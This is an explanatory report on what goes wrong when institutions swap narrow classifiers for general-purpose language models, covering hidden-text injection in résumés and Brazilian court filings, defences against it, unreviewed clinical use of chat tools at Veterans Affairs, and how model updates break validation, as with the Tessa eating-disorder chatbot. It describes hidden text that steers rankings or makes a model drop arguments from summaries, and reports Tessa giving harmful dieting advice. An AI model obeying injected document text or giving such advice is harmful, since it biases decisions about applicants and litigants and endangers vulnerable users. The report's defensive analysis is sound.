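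In a pool of ten, an applicant who is the only one to add text that steers the model gains 4.5 places. Each gains 2.5 if five do it, 1 if eight do and nothing if all ten do. The shrinking benefit therefore doesn't show that the model has become harder to fool. Applicants who add nothing each lose half a place for every applicant who cheats, so when eight cheat, the other two each fall four places. The experiment didn't measure this loss, but it is the main harm when manipulation is widespread.

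Real applicant pools are far from that point. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, about 9% of pools of ten will have exactly one such résumé and fewer than 1% will have more. A pool with any manipulator will therefore usually have only one, and a lone manipulator has the most to gain.

These effects may differ in size in current systems. Both models are well behind the newest ones, and the experiment covered only one job, with no filter for hidden text and no recruiter to check the ranking. The experiment still shows how much models can differ. The same sentence of praise improved an equally qualified applicant's place in 86% of rounds with DeepSeek and 7% with GPT-4o-mini. An institution that switches models may therefore change how easily such text can steer its tool, without noticing. According to Sagin, the Mato Grosso state court's LexIA tool was designed to let the court switch between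 models from different suppliers.

### Comparing visible text with extracted text

Brazil's courts began to prepare before the Parauapebas ruling. Rondônia's state court issued a note on hidden commands in 2025, and the Minas Gerais note came out a week before the ruling. On 9 June 2026 the CNJ endorsed a national security programme, Proseg-IA. It will identify exposed court systems, test them with manipulated documents, set contract requirements and organise the response to incidents. The CNJ wants courts to start with the most exposed systems because it fears that, if it demanded everything at once, they would comply only on paper.

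The CNJ first advises court systems to keep each passage's font size, colour and position when extracting text from a case file, then separate what a person would normally see from anything suspicious. Only the visible text should go to the model as the main basis for its work. Because suspicious text may be evidence, the system should store it with its page number rather than delete it, and record the finding in the case file so that the judge and both sides know about it.

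This advice conflicts with one of Rondônia's earlier measures, converting documents to plain text, because conversion removes the colour and size that show a passage was hidden. Sagin reports that the CNJ's national database already held 3.6 billion court documents in plain text by 2023. Anyone who searches it can find a suspicious sentence, but must check the original file to learn whether a reader could have seen it.

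The résumé study shows that comparing the two versions works much better than searching for suspicious wording. Zhang and colleagues tried three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found seven of the 100 and another found five. The third found 87 but flagged about 9,700 résumés in total. A hidden list of skills is worded like any other list of skills, so the wording doesn't reveal that it was hidden.

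False alarms are still a problem because decorative lettering, watermarks and unusual headers can look like hidden text. At 86% precision, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. An employer that automatically rejected flagged applicants would reject some of them because of the template they chose. The image-comparing detector also often ran out of time on résumés of more than 20 pages, and court files can run to hundreds. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time.

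A court could also give the model only text recovered from images of the pages. The model would then never receive white-on-white text, although Sagin says few modern systems work this way when a PDF already contains text. No comparison of this kind can catch an instruction in normal black type in an annex that nobody reads.

### Telling the model which text is data

Visible instructions need another defence, which is to mark the document as material to be analysed and tell the model to ignore any commands in it. The CNJ recommends labelling all case documents as untrusted data before they reach the model. Sagin offers lawyers a one-sentence version and calls it simple but effective, without giving measurements to support this.

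The courts of Acre adopted a longer version in July 2026. CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026) describes an 11-point protocol, written at a federal appeals court, that judges and staff paste into an AI tool at the start of each conversation. Under the protocol, the model must treat only the user's direct messages as instructions and check for signs of manipulation, such as false claims of authority and invisible characters. If it finds a serious sign, it must hold back its draft until the user confirms. Anyone can use the protocol immediately, even on a tool whose supplier provides no protection.

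A defensive instruction is also text in the prompt, so it works only if the model gives it more weight than the document, which doesn't happen in a successful injection. Such instructions probably stop many crude attempts, but a court can't rely on them to stop every attack.

A defensive prompt can also create a new risk. The sample published by CIJMG tells the model to report any injected command and then draft a section fining the person responsible the maximum amount. This conflicts with the same note's advice that a prompt should never leave the tool to weigh facts or evidence. If the model mistook a watermark for a command, the judge would receive a draft fining an innocent lawyer. It is much safer for judges to first ask the party whether the filing contains hidden text, as CIJMG also suggests.

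### Limiting what the tool can return and do

Restrictions on output work outside the model, so injected text can't switch them off. The CNJ suggests a fixed format for each task, such as a summary with fields for the facts, the requests and the disputed points, preferably with page references. Ordinary software can also block passwords and confidential data. If the tool is only supposed to summarise, the software can block phrases that belong in a ruling, such as an order granting a request.

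The council acknowledges that such filters are better at catching leaks than bias. A summary can have every required field, appear neutral and still omit the defendant's best argument because hidden text contained an instruction to leave it out. Baxi and colleagues restricted their models to returning a ranking, and the manipulation still worked. Restricting the format limits the kinds of damage possible, but it doesn't stop wrong answers that fit the format.

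Limiting a tool's permissions is the most dependable protection against more serious damage. Elias, Matias Advogados recommend strict limits on what AI agents connected to a firm's internal systems may do. A tool without email access can't email a confidential file, even if a document contains instructions to do so. A registry that replaces a classifier should therefore check what the old tool could access and have a specific reason for any access it adds.

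### Human reading

CIJMG calls the judge's own conduct when using AI the most effective barrier, and requires a person to check every generated text in full. Human supervision is also essential according to the CNJ and the national rules on AI in courts, but the CNJ considers it insufficient because review can become a formality when there are many cases.

What the reviewer reads matters as much as how carefully they read it. A reviewer who checks only the summary can't notice that an argument is missing from it. Reading the original filing on screen lets them compare the two, and although they won't see the white text, it won't influence them either. But this takes much of the time the tool was meant to save. The CNJ's compromise is to give reviewers a source for each statement and a list of any suspicious passages, and to train them to recognise signs of manipulation. This makes a partial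 check more useful, provided reviewers open some of the sources, including those for summaries that look normal.

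## How does the tool come to be used for work it was not approved for?

Restricted outputs, limited permissions and human checks all depend on an institution knowing what its tool is doing. With a general-purpose language model, a staff member can give the tool a different job by typing a different request.

### A prompt in place of a project

Suppose the housing agency has approved a tool for marking tenants' letters as urgent or routine, and a manager now wants to know which tenants are likely to fall behind on their rent. A narrow classifier can't answer that. Somebody would have to collect old letters, label them, train and test a new classifier, and connect it to the agency's systems. This takes money and several people's time, so the request will probably reach someone who can ask whether the agency should be making such predictions. If the tool is a language model with an open prompt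 box, the manager can paste in a letter and ask without telling anyone else.

Scope creep is the spread of a tool to uses nobody assessed it for. Institutions also expand their tools deliberately, when someone proposes a new task, tries the tool on it and decides whether to release it for that task. The important difference is whether anyone examined the new use before people relied on it.

Narrow classifiers slow scope creep but don't prevent it. The cost of rebuilding a classifier was the main reason new uses got reviewed, but staff can put its existing labels to a new use without rebuilding anything. For example, the agency could start using its "urgent" labels to decide which tenants get a free lawyer, and a wrong label would then do much more harm than delaying a reply.

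Lavingia had a first version of his contract tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) within days. To train a classifier for the same job, someone would have had to label contracts and, to do that, decide which ones the department needed.

### Clinical prompts at Veterans Affairs

The VA also gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) examines what happened when clinical staff began to use them. A clinician can paste a patient's information into the tool with a prompt, then copy the answer into the health record.

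Two employees had built an application where colleagues could share prompts. The inspectors found 135 prompts there and classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. This is a case of drift in use, but it involved no classifier, because the tools did writing that clinicians would otherwise do themselves.

The 79 prompts are 59% of those shared, but the clinical share of actual use may be different. People who upload prompts may not be typical users, and a prompt that someone tried once counts as much as one that a whole ward uses every day. The department has no way to measure how widely staff use the tools for clinical work, so the inspectors relied on activity at two internal discussion sites about AI, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Those numbers show a lot of interest, but not how many patients' records contain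 AI-written text.

Mistakes are just as hard to count, because the VA can't identify which notes staff wrote with AI. The inspectors searched the department's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI and staff may classify an incident by what happened to the patient without recording that a chat tool played a part. The inspectors warn of a risk but don't report any harm to a patient.

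The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation by Asgari and colleagues (2025) to indicate how often such tools go wrong. It found hallucinations (false content presented as fact) at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of them were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If the resulting rate of about 0.66% for major hallucinations applied independently to every sentence, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9934³⁰). The AI also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. But these rates depend heavily on the prompt, so they can't be assumed to hold for 79 prompts that the department has not evaluated.

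Clinicians could use the two tools for clinical work without breaking any rules, because the VA had approved the tools in general but had never defined which clinical uses were acceptable. It also encouraged people to use them. It ran training sessions on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT, while its guidance on appropriate clinical use was still a draft. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

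It was also unclear whose job it was to do so. The VA Office of Inspector General had already issued a warning in January, in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The review describes an informal collaboration between the department's chief AI officer and the head of its National AI Institute, which had three staff. Their teams did not coordinate with the department's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools. The department also had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

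### A similar tool with different rules

The VA treated another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, much more carefully. The tool, which is still in a pilot, listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the note for the medical record. The department classed it as high-impact, the federal label for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health. The VA therefore had to test it before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor its performance, train its users and provide human oversight.

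The VA didn't class the chat tools as high-impact, so none of those requirements applied to them. Yet most of the shared clinical prompts were for work similar to the Scribe's. A doctor who pastes an appointment transcript into Copilot Chat and asks for a note gets much the same result without the safeguards.

An institution can easily create this gap by assessing products instead of uses. The Scribe has one purpose, and its description makes clear that it affects patients. A chat tool's description covers almost any office task, so the institution would have to read the prompts to learn that people are writing medical records with it.

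VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. The inspectors call this analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool produces new text, such as an entry in a patient's record. The leaders are right that doctors look things up with general-purpose tools and remain responsible for what they do with the results. But a doctor who consults a website still has to write the note, whereas one who uses a chat tool has to check a finished note against their memory of the appointment and may find it harder to notice that a symptom is missing than that one is wrong.

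The leaders were also following a 2025 White House memorandum that told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One VA leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The memorandum also requires agencies to manage each risk in proportion to its size. With the chat tools, the lowest level was the individual clinician, who can check one note but can't find out how often a prompt fails across a thousand notes.

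A chat tool's abilities can also change after approval. Neither tool could search the web at the time of the review, so their information was out of date. The department has since enabled web search in Copilot Chat. This may well improve the answers, but a prompt someone tried last year may now draw on different material.

### The department's response

The inspectors recommended that the department define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, consider applying the Scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and include AI in its existing patient safety programmes. The under secretary for health agreed with the first recommendation "in principle" and with the other two in full. The target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the January warning, and the response contains no mention of suspending clinical use until then.

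The promised guidance will cover performance tests before deployment, continued monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. The patient safety centre has gained a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and it plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. That category will help only if the person filing a report knows AI was involved. The department also promises "transparency mechanisms", but doesn't say whether these will mark AI-written notes in patients' records.

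The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They wrote standard prompts, had colleagues review them, evaluated them, and checked the output against the original documents. An institution can therefore restore a review point without giving up the general-purpose tool.

### From Victor to MARIA

Brazil's Supreme Court expanded its use of AI in a more controlled way. *A revolução do DeepSeek para os grandes modelos de linguagem* (Macedo, 2025) describes four tools that the court introduced over about six years.

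| Tool | Launched | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | 2018 | Matches appeals to legal topics |
| RAFA 2030 | 2022 | Labels cases by UN development goal |
| VitórIA | 2023 | Groups similar cases |
| MARIA | 2024 | Drafts summaries and reports |

Victor identifies appeals that raise a legal question of general importance, which the court can settle for all similar cases at once. Building it was a large project. The court signed an agreement with the University of Brasília and supplied 22,000 appeals from 2014 to 2017, and the university team had to label documents by hand. The first version covered only the 27 most frequent topics. One of Victor's steps is to identify each document's type, which Braz and colleagues' classifier also does. VitórIA groups similar appeals, a task close to Victor's, but it still had to be developed separately.

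MARIA is the court's first generative tool. It runs on Google's Gemini and has no special training on the court's data, according to a developer interviewed in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Burgos, 2026). The court's technology staff write fixed prompts for each task. For a headnote, the official summary of a judgment, a clerk requests a draft based on the lead judge's written opinion. Users can't chat with the model or change its instructions, but they can report problems to the technology staff, who then adjust the prompt.

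Gemini could do far more than this, but a clerk can use only the functions the court has built into MARIA. A new use therefore has to go through someone other than the person who wants it, as it did with Victor. Another high court in Brasília, the Superior Court of Justice, instead has a tool called STJ Logos that helps judges' staff draft documents through chat commands.

Even so, MARIA's range of tasks has grown quickly. At its launch in December 2024, it drafted headnotes, prepared reports on appeals and answered a fixed list of questions about one type of new case. By September 2025, the court had added grammar correction, a search for relevant precedents and several more types of document.

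The court held back at least one function. Barroso and Mello (2025) report in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* that MARIA also acquired a tool for drafting decisions. Barroso, then the court's president, chose not to release it because he thought the idea was not mature enough and lacked a rigorous code of ethics. He and Mello still expect such use to become inevitable. The review point worked in this case, since someone with authority considered a new use and refused it. But the refusal depended on one president's judgment, and a successor could reverse it.

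### Did MARIA replace the classifiers?

MARIA did not replace the court's older tools, although Macedo writes that the classification phase had closed when it arrived. Victor was still labelling appeals in April 2025, four months after MARIA's launch, and Barroso and Mello describe all four tools as operating. MARIA took on drafting that staff had done, and none of the older tools could write text. RAFA 2030 also took over work that staff had done by hand. The court's history is therefore good evidence about how an institution adds a language model to its classifiers, but it can't show whether the language model would do the classifiers' work better.

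### What the court has published about testing

The court's AI unit reported that Victor's suggestions were 90% accurate in April 2025, when Victor covered about 775 topics. RAFA 2030 was more than 90% accurate on four development goals, which account for over 80% of the cases it labels. Neither figure shows how accurate the tools are on rare categories, and the RAFA 2030 figure excludes the other goals.

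The court began its work on generative AI in late 2023 with a public call for prototypes that could summarise appeals. Macedo reports that 23 companies finished a prototype and 22 submitted summaries for lawyers to assess. *Modelos de linguagem generativa e a prática decisória no STF* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that the court concluded in April 2024 that such a tool was feasible.

It is unclear how far those results apply to MARIA, because accounts of its origin conflict. Macedo traces it to the public call and to code that the consulting firm EloGroup provided with Microsoft. Gonçalves writes that it derives from Galileu, the labour courts' tool that reportedly found the hidden text in Parauapebas. Burgos writes that the court's own technology department built it. These accounts may refer to different parts of the system. MercoPress's *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool* (2024) credits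 the court's staff with the headnote function and separately links MARIA to Galileu.

The developer told Burgos that the court tracks response times, failed drafts and text quality but doesn't measure whether the headnotes are legally adequate. A test by Burgos provides some evidence on this. In October 2025, ten months after the launch, MARIA generated headnotes for 17 constitutional cases that already had human-written ones. Burgos compared both versions with the judge's opinion on ten criteria, including faithfulness to the result, invented facts, clarity and legal terminology.

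MARIA's headnotes were about as faithful to the opinions as those by the human writers, and only one of the 17 contained an invented fact. Their main weaknesses were in communication. The developers had favoured long drafts because they thought a reviewer could delete surplus text more easily than add what was missing. MARIA produced different headnotes for two cases with identical opinions.

These results are encouraging, but with one error in 17, the true error rate could be nearly 30%. They also apply only to headnotes in one class of case. MARIA's reports on appeals and its answers about new cases are separate uses, and each needs its own test.

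An experiment that Gonçalves describes shows how badly a language model can do on a related task. Porto (2025) used older OpenAI models, not MARIA, to draft the court's decisions in 15 appeals. Twelve drafts contained hallucinations, in 11 the models wrongly considered the merits of the appeal, and only one fully matched the court's conclusion. Yet the models had extracted the essential facts reasonably well. The models, prompts and criteria all differed from those in Burgos's test, so the error rates aren't directly comparable, and current models would probably do better. Even so, Barroso's caution looks sensible, because a court that saw good summaries and assumed that good decisions would follow could have made a serious mistake.

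### Human review and its cost

Staff and judges must check and adjust every text that MARIA generates. The CNJ's Resolution 615/2025 likewise requires human review when generative AI helps produce judicial decisions. The council has no administrative control over the Supreme Court, but according to Barroso and Mello, the court follows similar standards and keeps all four tools under human supervision.

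MercoPress reports that the court's case system also records each use of MARIA and stores the generated texts for possible audits. If someone found an error, the court could search those texts for similar errors, which the VA can't do with its clinical notes.

Thorough review takes time. The court said Victor took five seconds to do sorting that took an employee about 30 minutes. But Macedo cites a 2023 study by Salomão and Tauk that found no evidence of a significant productivity gain, because staff checked Victor's suggestions the same way they analysed appeals without it. A court under pressure to show savings may be tempted to check less. If staff stopped checking, the tool would go from suggesting labels to deciding them, without anyone writing a new prompt.

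### Is the flexibility worth it?

Flexible tools have benefits. The people who wrote the VA's clinical prompts know which paperwork takes up their time, and clinicians can fix a bad prompt the same afternoon instead of waiting for a central team. An institute with three staff could not have built a separate tool for each task.

Central control also makes a tool less adaptable. MARIA uses the same headnote prompt for every judge, so it can't suit each office's preferences, which its developer considers its main limitation. Staff who find an official tool too rigid may turn to a public chatbot, where the institution has no record of what they do. Inspectors could at least find the prompts at the VA, because they were in a shared application. Macedo reports that most Brazilian courts in a CNJ survey covering 2024 had no guidelines of their own for generative AI. The survey did not include the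 Supreme Court.

An agency could restore the review point through what Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, calls "use-case authorisation". It would approve each AI system for specified uses, then reassess and reauthorise the system before anyone repurposed it. This is straightforward for a classifier but difficult for a chat tool, because it is hard to define when an edited prompt becomes a new use, and requiring approval for every edit would remove most of the tool's value.

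To limit what the tool is used for, the same paper sorts public-service tasks by how much they vary and by whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. An employee could use the tool to rewrite a meeting invitation without asking anyone, but would need approval for a prompt that writes to a patient's record.

The number of approvals might be manageable. If one team took two weeks to test each prompt (an invented figure), testing all 79 clinical prompts at the VA would take about three years. But 73 of them were for notes or summaries, so a dozen well-designed templates might cover most of the demand, and the team could test those in about six months. Clinicians would lose some freedom to adapt the tool to their specialty. The department would also have to record which prompt produced each note, because a clinician can alter an approved template in seconds.

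## Does testing done on the old tool still count for the new one?

Approving a prompt for one use makes sense only if someone has tested it for that use. An institution that replaces a narrow classifier often has years of test results for the old tool and few or none for the new one. Inherited validation means treating the old results as evidence about the new tool. Institutions are tempted to do this because both tools do the same job, and staff may see the same screen before and after the change.

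### What carries over

A validation result applies only to the tool tested, the use it was tested for, and inputs like those in the test. The housing agency's old classifier had a recall of 85% on urgent letters, but that figure does not carry over to the language model that replaces it.

The agency can reuse much of the work behind the old test. Its reference labels still apply because a letter's correct label doesn't depend on which tool classifies it. It can also keep its procedures for drawing the sample, settling disagreements and calculating scores. Each kind of error does the same harm as before. The agency could therefore test the language model without labelling anything new. The test showed that the model missed three times as many urgent letters, which the agency would not have known if it had assumed that the 85% still applied.

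Error rates measured on the old tool don't carry over to the new one, because each tool makes its own mistakes. Thresholds don't carry over either, since a score of 0.90 may mean different things from different tools. Nor do results on subgroups. If the old classifier did equally well on letters in English and Spanish, this was partly luck in its training examples, and a replacement that is better overall could still be worse in Spanish.

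Even reference labels can go out of date, for example if the agency redefines "urgent". If staff produced the labels by correcting the old classifier's suggestions, the labels may favour that classifier, because people tend to accept plausible suggestions. And if the test documents are public, a language model may have trained on them, which would inflate its score.

### Does fixing the task help?

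Wang and colleagues argue that tests of a task-specific tool have three useful properties. They are targeted, because the tool has a stated purpose to measure it against. They are well scoped, because the evaluator can define which inputs the tool will receive and knows it will perform no other task. They are reproducible, because a second evaluator with the same data and metrics can check the result.

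General-purpose models lose these properties, according to Wang and colleagues. Developers train them to predict text, not to do a particular job, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. The results are weak evidence of how well a model will sort a court's filings, so a supplier's benchmark scores can't replace the old tool's tests.

But a court uses one model with one prompt for one task. It can test that combination on its own labelled filings, so the test again has a specific target. If the court's software also fixes the prompt and accepts only the listed answers, it is reasonably clear what the test covers.

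Wang and colleagues anticipate this reply. They write that "even when tasks are well-specified", performance depends on the prompt, fine-tuning and other adjustments, so the same model can behave very differently on what looks like the same task. This is a good reason not to test a model with one prompt and use it with another, but it is a much weaker objection to testing the exact set-up that the court will use.

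Reproducibility is harder to restore because the test result is also specific to one version of the model. How much this matters depends on how differently the next version behaves.

### The same prompt on a newer model

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured this directly. Their task, taken from search engine research, was to grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage of text answers a query. People had already graded the passages. The team kept the passages, human grades and prompts fixed and changed only the model, testing 23 versions from six product lines, including Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT Mini.

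One prompt asked the model for a grade directly. The other asked it to rate how well the passage answered a list of questions, and then converted the ratings into a grade. For some of the upgrades, the table shows how often the model's grade exactly matched the human one on the 2019 test set.

| Upgrade | Direct prompt | Question-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
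| GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4 nano | 41.0% → 51.1% | 44.2% → 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7% → 47.6% | 44.8% → 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |

Newer versions were sometimes better and sometimes much worse. Whether GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-4o mini depended on the prompt. It scored 20 points lower with one prompt and six points higher with the other.

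The correlation between model and human grades fell much less in that upgrade, from 0.61 to 0.56 with the direct prompt. This suggests that GPT-5 mini still put the passages in roughly the right order but set different cutoffs between the four grades. For an institution, the effect would be like a sudden change in its threshold.

A new version can also make new mistakes even when its average accuracy improves. Yu and colleagues counted the passages that an older version had graded correctly and its successor got wrong. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, accuracy with the direct prompt rose by more than half, yet 6.7% of passages went from right to wrong. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the figure was 28.0% with the direct prompt and 11.5% with the question-based one. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but that can't be right, because accuracy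 fell by more than a third in relative terms. The figure fits the other results only as a share of all passages, which means that GPT-5 mini misgraded about half of the passages its predecessor had graded correctly.

Chance doesn't explain such changes, at least for Gemini Flash, because three repeat runs of each version varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Small updates were fairly safe. With the direct prompt, only 2.3% of passages went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

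Most of the models in this study are small or cheap, and grading relevance is a matter of judgment. Sorting filings into obvious types would probably be more stable. Still, the study shows that keeping the task fixed makes a test meaningful for one version of a model, but the result doesn't carry over to the next version, even when the supplier, prompt and documents stay the same.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign works across updates, which makes it harder for an institution to recheck only the documents most at risk.

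Updates can also break the software around the model. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. A program that expects only a label could fail on the extra data. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that passed every test one day and code that failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have changed the model without announcing it, but a single different answer could also be due to chance.

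### When the tested version disappears

An institution could avoid all this by staying on the version it tested, but the supplier of a rented model decides how long that is possible. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5 from its service for developers on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in that version's name. It will then withdraw GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four.

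From then on, Emilia-Romagna's test results for GPT-4o will apply to a model that OpenAI's ordinary customers can't use. The region can run the simple classifiers from the same project for as long as it likes.

OpenAI announced the January withdrawals on 14 October, three months ahead. It promises in its policy to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable, and it gives no reason in its list for the shorter notice. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". A department with 79 clinical prompts would struggle to retest them all in three months, though that may be enough time to retest one.

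ChatGPT users can get even less time with a version. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after the date in the model's version name, although developers could still use it.

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the models they came from, so a customer that fine-tunes a rented model can still lose the version it tested. Self-service customers also can't start new fine-tuning after 6 January 2027. Customers could also lose their test procedure if it depends on the supplier. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its evaluation tool and for the prompts that customers had stored with it.

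An institution can keep an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, by running its own copy. If it rents the model from another company, it can still lose access. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists two open-weight OpenAI models for withdrawal from its data platform on 1 May, along with Claude Opus 4. Requests that still name one of those models fail after that date, which is inconvenient but alerts the customer to the change.

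Changes that come with a supplier's new release are harder to catch because, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out, institutions usually review only the changes they make themselves. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes the same problem for regulated products, which can start behaving differently even though their code hasn't changed. *Recursive Governance* recommends suspending the tool after such a change until it passes its tests again. That is sensible for high-risk uses, but it only works if the institution knows about the change.

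### The upgrade to Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, was a scripted system rather than a classifier. It had been tested unusually well before its supplier added a generative model.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the original Tessa worked. The chatbot led users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, critical comments and comparing oneself with other people. The researchers wrote its replies in advance, and the company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software. An AI component judged whether a user's message was positive, negative or unsure, so that Tessa could send the prewritten reply for that tone.

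*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this component means Tessa was never truly rule-based. It cites an exchange in which a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" But Chan and colleagues present that reply as a fault in the script, and tone detection as part of the fix. The component could pick the wrong scripted reply but couldn't write a new one.

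The team found such faults by reading transcripts at least once a month. Over six months they spent no more than 60 hours reviewing up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, and they rewrote the replies that caused trouble. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments they found only a few minor errors.

A randomised trial followed, in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used the chatbot or went on a waiting list. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports these results for the chatbot group compared with the waiting list.

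| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Larger reduction (d = −0.20) | Larger reduction (d = −0.19) |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Larger reduction (d = −0.29) | No significant difference |
| Acceptance of thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of staying free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

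Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is small, and means that the average woman in the chatbot group improved more than about 58% of those on the waiting list did. If 80% of the waiting list had stayed free of a disorder (an invented figure), their odds of doing so would be 4 to 1. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.13 gives the chatbot group odds of about 8.5 to 1, or roughly 90%. These are modest but worthwhile benefits for a cheap program.

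The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had funded the work, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). This allowed Tessa to give answers that nobody had written or read beforehand. Its name and place on the website stayed the same, so to visitors it still looked like the chatbot from the trial.

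In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It replied that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, aiming for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. The National Eating Disorders Association took Tessa offline on 30 May, within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots of the exchange.

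The trial could not have caught this, because the feature didn't exist at the time. Chan and colleagues had also screened out anyone who already appeared to have an eating disorder, whereas anyone could open the chatbot on NEDA's website. NEDA was also closing its telephone helpline, and its chief executive, Liz Thompson, had told volunteers in March that it would "begin to pivot" to Tessa. She later denied that Tessa was meant to replace the helpline, but people who would have called it were likely to try the chatbot, and even the original script had no trial evidence for them.

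### Who knew about the upgrade?

NEDA's explanation changed. NEDA first told Cheddar News that someone had "hacked" Tessa, and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Thompson told Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023) that Tessa was "a closed system" with preprogrammed replies. By June she was saying that Cass had changed Tessa without NEDA's knowledge or approval. Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that* relays a similar statement to the *Wall Street Journal*. Rauws maintained that NEDA's contract covered the change.

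Software limited to prewritten replies can't give diet advice that nobody wrote into it, so NEDA's early statements about how the software worked were probably wrong. The statements are consistent with NEDA believing it still had the tool from the trial.

The parties also disagree about earlier signs of trouble. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa encouraged a user to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws says this text came from the script, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, says her team didn't write it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature. If so, someone at NEDA had seen its output months before Maxwell did, but Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. None of these accounts includes the contract or a log of changes, either of which might settle the matter.

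Thompson also told VentureBeat (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023) that "off messaging" made up only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, during a surge in traffic that included attempts to trick the chatbot. That is still about 25 messages. An average over all messages is also the wrong measure, because people who ask about food and weight are the most likely to receive diet advice. With the original script, the team could have read every reply before any user saw it.

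### Perspective API also changed unseen

Narrow classifiers can change without warning too. Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The *New York Times* adopted it for comment moderation in June 2017 (Roberts, 2017). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and identifies 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 50 used it to measure behaviour in online discussions, 61 to help evaluate language models, and 29 to filter the text used to train them.

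Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time and did not announce every update, which made scores from different dates hard to compare. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had scored by September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). Because the classifier had changed, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

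Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models in a public ranking that was only about six months old. Toxicity scores changed for thirteen models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. Anyone who had used that ranking to choose between models was partly comparing versions of Perspective.

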